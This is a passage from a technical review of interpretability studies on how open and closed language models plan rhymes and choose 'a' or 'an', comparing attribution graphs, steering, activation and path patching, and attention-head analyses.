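Open models show signs of both mechanisms. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found features near the end of a line that direct attention back to the first line. In Gemma-2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that attend steadily to the end of the first line but affect the output only at certain words. So a model may have a timing cue that works through attention even if the graph doesn't show one.

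### Influence that passes through the text

Even if attention were fully explained, a single graph would not contain the whole plan. Each graph works back from the possible next tokens at one position. In the graph for "rabbit", the words "like", "a" and "starving" enter as token embeddings, which have no incoming edges. But the model wrote those words itself, and it wrote "like" partly because of the "rabbit" features. The graph therefore omits the route that runs from the plan through "like" to "rabbit".

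The graph can make the plan look less important than it was. "Like a starving" already suggests that an animal will follow, so the graph may trace part of the support for "rabbit" to these words. That correctly explains the last prediction, but it leaves out why the model wrote those words.

The second graph, for "like", supplies one missing piece. A full account would need a graph for every word of the line, and these graphs wouldn't combine into one because the model samples a token between each graph and the next, which isn't a linear step. Suppose a plan raises the probability of "like" from 40% to 60%. In about one sample in five, the plan changes the word, and every later position is computed from different text. In the other samples, it has no effect by this route. An edge that measures a rise in the logit for "like" can't represent what happens to the rest of the line in either case.

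Maar and colleagues measured how much of a plan ends up in the text. They had 23 open models write second lines for couplets, 1,000 for each of ten rhyme sounds. They then deleted the last word of the second line and had the model fill it in. They also deleted the first line, so the prompt no longer contained the word to rhyme with. All 23 models still produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other nine sounds appeared. The earlier words in the second line had evidently made that sound more likely.

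Some of this may be due to subject matter rather than planning for a rhyme. First lines that end in "night" may tend to be about darkness, and second lines about darkness may tend to end in "light". Maar and colleagues also steered the models towards a different rhyme without changing the first line, and the new lines favoured the new sound about as strongly as the original lines had favoured theirs. This makes a purely topical explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because they made each steering vector by averaging over lines with a given rhyme, and those lines could share subjects too.

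The experiments on Haiku partly separate the two routes. In one, Lindsey and colleagues kept the second line fixed and changed only the features at the line break. Because the text was the same with and without the intervention, any effect on the last word had to travel through attention. In another, they let the model rewrite the line, which meant the plan could also affect the last word through the new words, so the result combines both routes.

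### What steering establishes

Steering acts on the original model, so its effect on the output doesn't depend on whether the attribution graph is complete. For the "grab it" couplet, steering shows that the state at the line break can determine a word several tokens later, which is the causal part of forward planning. The same state also influences "like" and the structure of the line, as backward planning requires. Attention heads must have carried the information across positions, but the experiments don't identify them or explain why they attended to the line break.

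The rewritten lines are especially useful evidence because the graph doesn't cover them. The original run has no attention patterns for words the model didn't write in it, so the model had to work out where to attend from each new word. It still reached the injected ending in 70% of the 25 poems. Whatever rules guide how the model reads and times a plan, they seem to work for words other than the one it would have chosen.

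In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) stress-tested small open models and found that the position of the effect also matters. When the prompt ended just before the rhyme word, steering worked at only one position, as in Haiku, but that position was the last token. Random directions also had most of their influence there, since a change at the last token acts directly on the next prediction. An effect confined to one position therefore does not by itself indicate planning. The evidence from Haiku is stronger because the effective position came several tokens before the word it changed.

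Jacopin then steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened 703 of 720 lines. After excluding lines that ended on the injected word itself, Jacopin found no detectable shift towards the injected sound in the rhyme six words later. Steering at a line break can therefore change the next word without creating a plan. The injected words in Haiku's poems are informative about planning because they came at the end of the line. Jacopin's models had at most 2.6 billion parameters and much smaller transcoders than Anthropic's, and Jacopin treats the result as a limit on how widely the Haiku finding applies, not as a refutation.

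It is less certain that Haiku uses its plans the same way when nobody intervenes. An injected feature may affect the line because it is unusually strong. Lindsey and colleagues don't give the steering strength for the poems, but in another experiment they needed six times a feature's natural activation to turn antonyms into synonyms. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence, since the model had activated that feature itself. But they suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which pushes the model away from the word as well as removing the plan. Ma and Rui leave the same question open for Gemma-3-27B. Transplanting a state from another poem into one position redirects the rhyme, but the model might not rely on that position in ordinary writing.

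## What do fixed-attention graphs show about planning in open models?

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on how it plans rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They made attribution graphs for five sizes, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and describe their work as the largest such study of open models.

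The models' two main tasks were choosing "a" or "an" before a noun they had not yet written and completing a rhyming couplet. Graphs with fixed attention suit the article task because the expected noun influences the article at a single token position. In a couplet, information about the rhyme has to move from one line to the next, and whether it does depends on attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph.

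### Choosing an article before its noun

A typical prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but the model has to write the article first, and it can't reliably choose the right one without some idea of the noun. Hanna and Ameisen used 458 such descriptions (108 of professions and 350 of objects), 105 of which call for "an". Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and the researchers filtered them by hand and rewrote some where necessary. They put one solved example before each prompt because the models otherwise didn't continue with an article.

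Recall here is the share of prompts calling for a given article on which the model predicted that article. Recall of "a" was above 80% at every model size, but a model that always answered "a" would score 100%, so recall of "an" is the better test. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never predicted "an", the 4B and 8B models predicted it on some of the prompts that called for it, and the 14B model did so on more than 80% of them.

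When given the correct article, the smaller models often went on to write the intended noun, so their problem wasn't simply that they didn't know it. A similar task with numbers shows this more clearly. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

In the 14B model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for accounting activate features that promote the word "accountant". Those features in turn activate features that raise the logit of "an". All these steps take place at "is", the last position of the prompt, so the signal can pass between features along the residual stream, and the edges don't depend on attention weights. The graph doesn't explain why attention heads brought information from "financial records" to "is", but we can see how the expected noun influences the article without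 knowing that.

### Testing the article circuit

To test this account, Hanna and Ameisen used a rule to find planning features automatically. A feature counted if it was active at "is" and either it promoted the planned noun (or the start of it) or that noun appeared in five of the ten texts that most activated the feature. They set these features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly, and multiplied the features' activations by five on prompts it had got wrong.

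As expected, when the right answer was "an", zeroing the features lowered its probability and boosting them raised it a great deal, including in the 4B and 8B models. When the right answer was "a", neither intervention had much effect. This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs the noun mainly to override it. As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Zeroing these occasionally did harm, but boosting them didn't help.

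They had to rule out a simpler explanation. The vector that an "accountant" feature writes might happen to point partly towards the output "an". That would be enough to favour "an" when combined with a general tendency to produce an article after "is", without any features in between. So they repeated the interventions while freezing the model's other features, which meant that an intervention could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as it helped. The planning features must therefore work largely through other features, as the graph indicates.

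The same comparison can reveal steps missing from a graph. In Chinese, a number before a noun takes a measure word that depends on the noun, much as English has "four head of cattle". The graphs often had features for the noun but none for the specific measure word. Using ten prompts, Hanna and Ameisen replaced one prompt's noun features with another's. In the most successful model, this produced the other prompt's measure word in 52% of cases. Freezing the other features roughly halved the effect, which suggests that the transcoders failed to capture some intermediate features.

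Hanna and Ameisen argue that the model hasn't just learned "an accountant" as if it were one long word, because the number task gave similar results and "is 1 dog left" is a much less plausible unit. But the models did poorly in Spanish, where they had to choose between "el" and "la" and their recall of "la" never exceeded 60%. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. So even such short-range planning depends on the task and language.

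These interventions measured only the article's probability, so they test backward planning. Forward planning would require the "accountant" feature at "is" to help cause "accountant" two tokens later. The model could instead work out the noun again at "an", since the description is still in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen separately used these features to steer models that were continuing children's stories, and the models often wrote the planned noun. This shows that the features can cause the noun, but not that the model relies on them when it answers the original prompts. Any such influence would have to move from "is" to the next position through attention, so even this task isn't entirely confined to one position.

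### What changes with size

The 4B and 8B models seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism. They had many planning features active when they correctly predicted "an" and far fewer when they failed. The 14B model had many in both cases, and the two smallest models had few in either. The 4B and 8B models therefore seem to fail at least partly because they don't activate these features enough.

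Feature counts are hard to compare across model sizes because each model needs its own transcoders, which may differ in quality. Jacopin raises this problem for any comparison between model sizes, after finding that steering had a stronger effect in Qwen3-0.6B than in Qwen3-1.7B. The rise in recall is unaffected because it involves no transcoders.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, provide an independent check, also without transcoders. They studied three open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained a linear map that takes a model's state just before it produces an article and predicts its state one position later, just before it produces the following word. In late layers, the five most likely words according to the predicted state included the actual word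 in about 90% of cases.

They had already found a direction in the models' token embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. It correctly separated nearly all the words whose spelling is misleading, such as "hour" and "university". They used the linear map to find the corresponding direction in the state before the article. Shifting the state along this direction switched the choice between "a" and "an" in 84–90% of cases at the best layer.

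Kim and Lee kept only Wikipedia passages on which the model already predicted both the article and the next word correctly. Their result therefore shows that small models can use the coming word's sound, but not how often they do, so it need not conflict with the finding that small Qwen-3 models always predict "a". It also leaves open which computations link the expected word to the article, and the attribution graphs provide some evidence about this.

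### The couplet circuit

For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write first lines on topics from first love to urban life, and kept 985 of them. Each model then wrote a second line for each, taking the most likely token at each step. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% when also counting words that shared only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

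The graphs cover only couplets that rhymed, up to 100 per model, and each graph traces back from the rhyming word. One of the 14B model's couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In Haiku's couplet, features for specific candidate words were active at the line break, before the second line began. In Qwen-3, the relevant features are active at the end of the first line and represent a sound. Often one feature represents the vowel and another the final consonant.

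Hanna and Ameisen describe the circuit in the larger models as follows:

1. The model starts the second line with little planning.
2. Further into the line, "near end of line" features become active.
3. These make attention heads attend back to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features mark the position.
4. The heads copy the rhyme sound from there into the second line.
5. The copied sound raises the logits of words that rhyme, and the model eventually writes one.

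The graph can support the fourth and fifth steps, because it can contain an edge from a feature for "-ayed" at "stayed" to a similar feature in the second line, and further edges from there to "laid". It can't support the third step, which is a claim about why the heads attend where they do, because no edge in the graph can represent that.

Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that their edge weights leave out any effect a feature has on attention patterns, but they call this approach "often useful in practice". That is reasonable for the article circuit. In the couplet circuit, the weights leave out the step that starts the transfer, so Hanna and Ameisen needed other experiments to support it.

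### How well do experiments support the attention step?

The tests identified features by where they activated most strongly, not by edges in the graph. A feature counted as "end of line" if at least seven of its ten strongest activations came just before a token containing a line break, and as "near end of line" if they came two to four tokens before one. In most of these tests, the models generated new text, so they computed new attention patterns as they went.

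| What Hanna and Ameisen changed | How | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "End of line" features, early in the second line | Multiplied by 5 | The line ended too soon |
| "End of line" features, after the second line's rhyme | Multiplied by −5 | The line ran on |
| "End of line" features, at the end of the first line | Multiplied by −5 | Fewer than 20% of second lines rhymed |
| "Near end of line" features, early in the second line | Multiplied by 5 | The rhyme came more than two tokens early |
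| "Near end of line" features, during the second line | Multiplied by −5 | Fewer than 20% of second lines rhymed |
| Five heads' attention to the end of the first line | Moved to the first token of the text | Rhyming fell, but less than in the row above |

The rhyming results in the table are for models larger than 0.6B. When "near end of line" features were too strong, the models often rhymed early and repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". This fits the idea that the features signal that a rhyme is due. But these results alone don't show that the signal works through attention, because the features could act directly on later MLPs that choose rhyming words.

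The test in the last row addresses this. Hanna and Ameisen recorded attention patterns in a normal run and again with the "near end of line" features multiplied by −6. They picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most on average across couplets. In the second run, these heads instead attended to the first token of the text, which often receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The researchers then left the features unchanged and shifted only these heads' attention in the same way. The models rhymed 20–30% more often than when the features were suppressed, but far less than their original 100%.

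This is decent evidence that "near end of line" features influence attention and that the affected heads help with rhyming. How much of the features' effect passes through those heads is unclear. The rhyme rate starts at 100% because Hanna and Ameisen selected couplets that already rhymed. Any change that merely led the model to write a different line would tend to lower the rate towards the model's ordinary level, about 60% for the 14B model. A fall to below 20% is clearly larger than that. The smaller fall from moving the heads' attention is less conclusive, and Hanna and Ameisen don't report a comparison with five other heads.

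The evidence that "end of line" features attract the attention is weaker. Suppressing them at the end of the first line stopped most rhymes without making the text noticeably less fluent. Hanna and Ameisen infer that the features probably act through the heads' keys, but they didn't measure whether attention to that position fell. Suppressing the features could also have changed what the heads copied from there, or weakened the rhyme features themselves. To separate these possibilities, one could change the keys at that position but not the values.

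### Changing the rhyme

If the rhyme features at the end of the first line act as a plan, replacing them should change the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their activation, choosing both numbers by trial and error. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the new lines rhymed exactly with the new sound, and up to 60% had at least the right vowel. This effect is large because the 14B model normally produced an exact rhyme only about 60% of the time.

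Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the larger models plan forward. This is true by their definition, but it may be a weak form of planning. A feature for "-ayed" at "stayed" also describes the word the model has just processed. The model may only represent how that word sounds and retrieve that sound when producing a rhyme. Injecting a different sound would then change the rhyme even if the model hadn't planned the second line. Haiku's "rabbit" feature is different because "rabbit" didn't appear in the first line.

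The steering also changed words earlier in the second line. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines departed from the original sooner than randomly sampled lines did. In the two smallest models, steering changed no more than sampling did. But these changes alone don't show backward planning, which requires the new words to prepare for the new rhyme.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered second lines, then had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new sound. If the earlier words in the steered line had made the new rhyme easier to reach, the model should have produced that rhyme more often there than in the original line, but it succeeded about equally often in both. Without steering, it ended the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the new words didn't do much to rule that rhyme out either. The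 8B and 14B results leaned slightly towards backward planning, but Hanna and Ameisen found no strong evidence of it.

However, the first line stayed in the prompt throughout this test, so the model could still retrieve a rhyme from it, whatever the second line said. Modest preparation might therefore have made little difference. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line before having the model fill in the last word, and they found signs of backward planning in all 23 of their models.

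### Planning a phrase instead of a line

A few of the 14B model's couplets had a different kind of graph, in which features for a specific word, such as "night", were active shortly before the model wrote it. This typically happened when the word ended a set phrase like "in the night". These features could be evidence that the model was planning the phrase but not the whole line.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening such features while models continued fragments of children's stories, which don't call for a rhyme. The models often wrote the target word, and sometimes the words before it changed to fit. With "dream" features strengthened, for example, one model wrote that a boy "had a recurring dream". The researchers checked whether each output contained the target word, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the words before it had adapted to it. The share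 of outputs that passed all three checks rose with model size, but was only about 10% for the 14B model. It also depended on how much the features were strengthened, since strengthening them too much made models write the word where it didn't fit.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model must represent the coming word and also prepare for it, and choosing an article takes different preparation from writing a line of verse. Ordinary pre-training may provide little incentive to learn this. The model always receives the correct preceding words from the training text, even if it predicted something else, so it never has to finish a sentence after choosing the wrong article. They expect reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs to encourage planning more, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

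## Can interventions find the heads that carry a plan?

The attribution graphs for Qwen-3 showed a rhyme sound moving from one line to the next, but Hanna and Ameisen needed separate experiments to argue that certain features had directed the attention. Two other studies, one by Maar and colleagues and one by Ma and Rui, trace rhymes without transcoders or attribution graphs. Both change a model's internal state at one position, check whether the rhyme changes, and then look for the attention heads that carried the change. This lets them identify individual heads, which an attribution graph adds together in a single edge.

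### Steering the rhyme from one position

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. To switch a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", they took 85 first lines with each rhyme and recorded the model's state at one layer and position near the end of the line. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, slightly enlarged:

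s = 1.5 · (average state for "pain" lines − average state for "sick" lines).

They added this vector to the residual stream at that layer and position, then let the model write the second line as usual. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position that worked best.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme did without steering. As with the rhyme features in Qwen-3, this is weaker evidence of a plan than it may seem. Steering usually worked best in the lower layers, so the vector may just make the model treat "sick" as if it were "pain".

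The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Consistent with this, a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the line break after the second line, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the line break.

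The plan at the line break seems to specify a sound more than a particular word. Steering between "night" and "light" changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had features for specific candidates such as "rabbit".

### Two heads that read the rhyme

Maar and colleagues then examined how the rhyme gets from the line break to the second line in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They steered at the line break in layer 27 and looked for points around the middle of the second line where this strongly changed the model's prediction. In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick" and the second begins "And stood for years, enduring". The model normally continues with "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it prefers "sun and rain".

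Two heads, L30H3 (head 3 in layer 30) and L31H15, seemed especially important. To test them, the researchers ran the model without steering but replaced the two heads' outputs at the current token with those from the steered run. They then measured the logit for the first token of the steered continuation minus the logit for the first token of the original continuation.

| Rhyme word, original / steered | No steering | Two heads patched | Full steering | Effect recovered |
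|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trick" / "rain" | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| "vain" / "sick" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "sing" / "light" | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| "night" / "sing" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In the first row, steering raises the difference by 8.08 and patching the two heads raises it by 7.21, which is 89% as much. In the last row, patching recovers two thirds of the effect, but the model still gives its original continuation a higher probability.

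The tokens measured here come before the rhyme word, so the two heads carry information that affects how the line leads up to its rhyme, as backward planning requires. This is good evidence for these four couplets, but it doesn't show how often the heads matter, because the researchers chose points where steering had a large effect.

Both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They do this at every token of the second line, yet they contribute significantly to the prediction only at certain words, usually near the end. Since the states they copy from don't change either, each head adds nearly the same vector at every word. Something later in the network must determine when that vector matters. Maar and colleagues found that the MLPs in layers 30 to 39 turn the copied information into specific predictions, and patching these MLPs recovered almost all of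 the steering effect.

Llama models may have heads that read the rhyme directly from the word that needs a rhyme. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes a "phoneme mover head" in Llama 3.2 that attends from the last token of the prompt to that word. The head's output vectors correspond roughly to words that sound similar.

### The shift from rhyme word to line break

Ma and Rui asked where the network holds the rhyme information at each layer, and whether that location changes. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

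They began with probes. On ordinary text, a probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone. In the couplets, the rhyme word came an average of about eight tokens after the line break, and a probe on the state at the line break predicted it much better.

Ma and Rui then applied activation patching to test whether the model uses this information. They used five pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differed only in the last word of the first line: doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night, grief/pain, and fright/fear. The words in each pair have similar meanings but different sounds, so a change in rhyme is unlikely to come from a change in subject.

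For each pair, they copied the state at one position and layer from the second prompt's run into the first prompt's run. They sampled the second line 20 times and counted how often it used the second prompt's rhyme. For example, when they replaced the state for "doom" with the one for "dread", one line ended with "a creaking bed". Replacing the state with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the second prompt's rhyme.

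In the early layers of the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word was highly effective and patching the line break did very little. Around layer 30, the effect of patching the rhyme word dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33.

We would expect this crossover if heads near layer 30 copy the rhyme to the line break and later positions then read it from there. These heads would copy the new sound if we changed the rhyme word in layer 10, but by layer 40 they would already have copied the old one. The opposite would hold at the line break, where a change in layer 10 comes too early because the heads still add the original rhyme in later layers.

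Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no such shift. Patching the rhyme word remained effective throughout, and patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer, even though probes could decode the rhyme there. When writing the second line, these models apparently get the rhyme directly from the rhyme word.

The 63% figure is imprecise. Results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and the 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78% is itself rough because there were only five pairs. The shift itself is better established, because Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering vectors for ten rhyme sounds, using 100 prompts per sound to make the vectors and other prompts to test them. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40. Steering at the line break again had almost no effect in the other two large models.

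A separate experiment suggests that the line break isn't essential. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the rhyme word, the line break or both in Gemma 3 27B. The model rhymed poorly with both blocked, but still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well with only one blocked. Its preparation scores were highest with neither blocked. When attention to the rhyme word was blocked, the line break could presumably still attend to it, since otherwise the sound could not have reached the second line.

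These results are compatible. When the two positions contain different rhymes, the one at the line break usually overrides the other in later layers. When the line break is unavailable, the model can take the rhyme from the original word instead. Softmax may help, because blocking one position redistributes its attention weight to the others.

### Five heads that gather the rhyme

Ma and Rui next looked for the heads that bring the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing any single head's output there had no measurable effect. So they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attended from the line break to the rhyme word, and replaced the outputs of several at once.

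Three heads attended almost exclusively to the rhyme word, with weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. Replacing all three did almost nothing, but replacing the top five produced the other rhyme in 46% of lines. When too few heads are replaced, the others may supply enough of the original rhyme to determine the outcome. A search that tested heads one at a time would have missed all five.

Replacing a head's output doesn't show where the head got its information, so Ma and Rui also used path patching. This method changes only what travels along a chosen route and leaves the rest of the network as it was. They did it in two stages:

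1. They ran the original prompt but replaced the state at the rhyme word with the one from the other prompt. They recorded what each candidate head then wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the original prompt again with the rhyme word unchanged, and inserted the recorded outputs of the chosen heads at the line break.

In the second run, the only information about the other rhyme is what the chosen heads picked up in the first run. If the model then writes the other rhyme, that information must have travelled from the rhyme word through those heads to the line break, and from there to the output.

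Intervening on the top five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the other rhyme in 57% of lines. Ma and Rui got 63% by replacing the entire state at the line break in the best layer. Intervening on random sets of heads or a control set based on the comma had no effect, and neither did replacing MLP outputs at the line break.

This is strong evidence that a small group of heads can carry the rhyme to the line break, but weaker evidence that the group has exactly five members. The rate varied between 44% and 57% with five to nine heads, and was 47% with ten and 32% with fifteen. The head results also come from the same five prompt pairs, and the interval for the share recovered extends beyond 100%. Ma and Rui note that other rhymes might use other heads.

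### When does fixed attention do harm?

The five heads in Gemma-3-27B move information about the rhyme to the line break before the second line, while L30H3 and L31H15 in Gemma 2 9B move it from the end of the first line to the words of the second. The two studies therefore identify different halves of the path that information takes, in different models. Holding attention patterns fixed could affect our understanding of each half differently.

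It should do little harm for the two reading heads. Their attention pattern is constant along the second line, so it can't explain why the rhyme takes effect at one word and not another. The later MLPs determine where the rhyme takes effect, and an attribution graph can represent this if the transcoders capture the relevant features.

For a given couplet, a graph that treats the gathering heads' attention weights as constants would also correctly show what the heads copy from the rhyme word. But, as with Haiku's couplet, it wouldn't show how they find that word.

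Treating attention as fixed does the most harm when a change in attention determines the timing, as seems to happen in the Qwen-3 couplet circuit. The graph then shows the sound arriving in the second line but not why it arrives at that point.

We can distinguish these cases without a transcoder by plotting a head's attention weights at each word of the second line. If the weights are constant, the timing must come from elsewhere. If the weight on the first line rises as the rhyme approaches, a fixed-attention graph will omit whatever causes the rise.

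However, an attention pattern that is constant along a line might still change if someone suppressed a feature. To test this, we have to let the model recompute its attention after the intervention. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) measured this in Gemma 2 2B while steering it towards another rhyme. The largest change among the model's 208 heads was a fall of 0.046 in one attention weight. This result comes from a single prompt, and Jacopin steered at the last token before the rhyme word, so we can learn little from it about plans that form at a line break.

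### Two verdicts on backward planning

Maar and colleagues conclude that all 23 of their models plan backward, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found no strong evidence of backward planning in Qwen-3 couplets. The disagreement is more likely to come from their tests than from their choice of models, because both studies included the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen-3. Both tests remove the last word of the second line and have the model fill it in, but under different conditions.

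| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line of the couplet | Removed | Kept |
| Steering while the model fills in the word | None | Towards the new rhyme |
| Comparison | The line's intended rhyme against the average for nine other sounds | The steered line against the original line |
| Result | Above chance in all 23 models | About equal |

Suppose the words of a line raise the chance of the intended rhyme sound from 5% to 15%. Maar and colleagues would detect this easily, because they sample many completions and the sound would appear three times as often. With the first line removed, the words of the second line are also the only source of information about the rhyme.

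The same preparation could have no visible effect in Hanna and Ameisen's test, where the first line and the steering already supply a rhyme. How they chose the last word may also matter. In most of their couplet experiments, they took the model's most likely token at each step. If they did so here, a rise in probability from 5% to 15% would usually leave the chosen word unchanged.

The two results can therefore both be correct. The test without the first line detects any trace of the rhyme in the second line, even a weak one. When the first line is included, the test detects preparation only if that preparation helps a model that already has access to the rhyme. This second test is closer to the model's situation when it writes a couplet, so its negative result suggests that the preparation has little practical value for Qwen-3, but doesn't rule out that some exists.

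The positive result also has a weakness, because lines on the same subject may favour the same rhyme even without a plan. Ma and Rui's prompt pairs could help. They counted only the rhyme at the end of the line, which tests forward planning. One could also take the second lines written for "fright" and "fear", remove the first lines and the last words, and see whether the model still recovers the right sounds. Since the two subjects are so similar, a difference would be harder to attribute to the topic.

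Patching heads L30H3 and L31H15 probably gives the most direct evidence so far of backward planning in an open model's couplets, because these heads read from the end of the first line and patching them changes the words before the rhyme. The evidence covers one model and four couplets.

### What patching leaves open

Patching can identify a head without explaining why it attends where it does. When researchers replace a head's whole output with its output from another run, they transfer the effects of both where it attended and what it copied. To separate the two, they could insert only the attention pattern from that run, or only the values.

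Even then, patching can reveal only what differs between the two runs. In each of Ma and Rui's pairs, both prompts end the first line with a rhyme word, a comma and a line break. Any features that make the heads attend to the end of a line are probably active in both prompts, so exchanging them changes nothing. The experiment can show which heads carry "-ight" or "-ear", but not how those heads come to attend to the word that needs a rhyme. Testing that would require prompts that differ in some other way, such as a couplet and a poem with alternating rhymes.

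Researchers therefore need a hypothesis before they start, because they have to choose an alternative output, a pair of inputs that should lead to different outputs, and a position to change. A wrong choice can make a method look useless. Jacopin first tried six ways to change the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, including patching and steering with average differences, and none produced the intended rhyme. The patching and steering acted at the last token before the rhyme word, whereas Maar and colleagues succeeded at the end of the first line. Position may not be the only reason for the failure, but a negative result at one position is weak evidence about the others.

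Attribution graphs have an advantage here because they can reveal something nobody was looking for. For example, the graph for Haiku's couplet led Lindsey and colleagues to the line break.

### A more automatic search

Attribution patching makes it less necessary to guess where to look. It estimates the effects of many replacements at once instead of running the model again for each. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In edge attribution patching, the estimate for a connection from component u to component v is

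score(u → v) ≈ (z*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM.

Here zᵤ is u's output on the original prompt and z*ᵤ is its output on the altered one. M is the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits, and ∇ᵥM is the rate at which M changes with v's input. The score is large if u's output differs between the prompts in a direction that strongly affects M when added to v's input.

Earlier automatic methods usually gave each connection one score for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead. If a connection scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the total is zero and the search discards it. A connection with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On one task in GPT-2 small, avoiding the cancellation changed about 17% of the top 1% of connections, while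 changing only the sample of prompts changed about 4%.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each position separately and adds connections between positions. For every head, it calculates how the head's output would change if one position's value, key or query came from the altered prompt. It then multiplies this change by the gradient of M with respect to the head's output. When a key or query changes, the method recomputes the softmax instead of holding attention fixed. Separate scores for values, keys and queries indicate whether a position matters because of what a head copies or where it attends.

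This distinction would be useful for couplets. A head like L30H3 should have high value scores at the end of the first line. If attention supplies the timing, as it seems to in Qwen-3, the query scores should be high near the end of the second line. But they would only show this if the original and altered prompts differed in how close the second line is to its end. If the prompts differed only in the rhyme word, the query might be much the same in both, and its score would be close to zero.

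Haklay and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, but not on rhyme planning. Their tasks included choosing a later year in a sentence about a war, working out which of two people receives a drink, and resolving a pronoun in sentences that elicit gender bias. On every task, the position-aware circuits reproduced the model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position.

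Prompts of different lengths are hard to compare position by position, because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. The researchers solve this by dividing every prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and adding up the scores within each span. A language model can propose and apply the labels, and these worked about as well as human labels when it was given information about which tokens most influenced the studied model. But the spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, which would be a serious restriction for lines of verse that a model writes freely. The later *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still makes one decision per connection for all positions and leaves position-aware discovery to future work.

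The method still needs an altered prompt and a chosen output, and its components are whole heads and MLPs. A high query score at a word near the end of a line would show that the state there helps direct a head back to the rhyme, but not which of the many features in that state are responsible.

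## How can an attention score be explained by pairs of features?

We have to split up the attention score to find out which features make a head attend from one word to another. We can do this because the score comes from a dot product, which is a simple multiplication. The softmax is harder to split, but it is applied after the score is computed.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) writes each attention score in GPT-2 small as a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. The method first traces an output back through a graph with fixed attention, then picks out the important heads and splits their scores into these pairs. It can repeat these steps when one head's attention depends on another's. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues applied the same idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, calling it QK attribution,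 and added a systematic record of which heads carry each edge of an attribution graph.

### Multiplying out the score

If we combine a head's query weights, key weights and scaling factor into one matrix, W_QK, its score for a query position i and a key position j is

score(i, j) = xᵢ · W_QK xⱼ.

This expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two residual stream vectors when the other stays constant. Now suppose that an SAE has rewritten each vector as a sum of features:

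x = Σ_f a_f v_f + b + r.

Here a_f is a feature's activation, v_f is its decoder vector, b is a constant bias, and r is the error, the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Substituting this sum on both sides and multiplying out gives

score(i, j) = Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g (v_f · W_QK v_g) + terms that involve a bias or an error.

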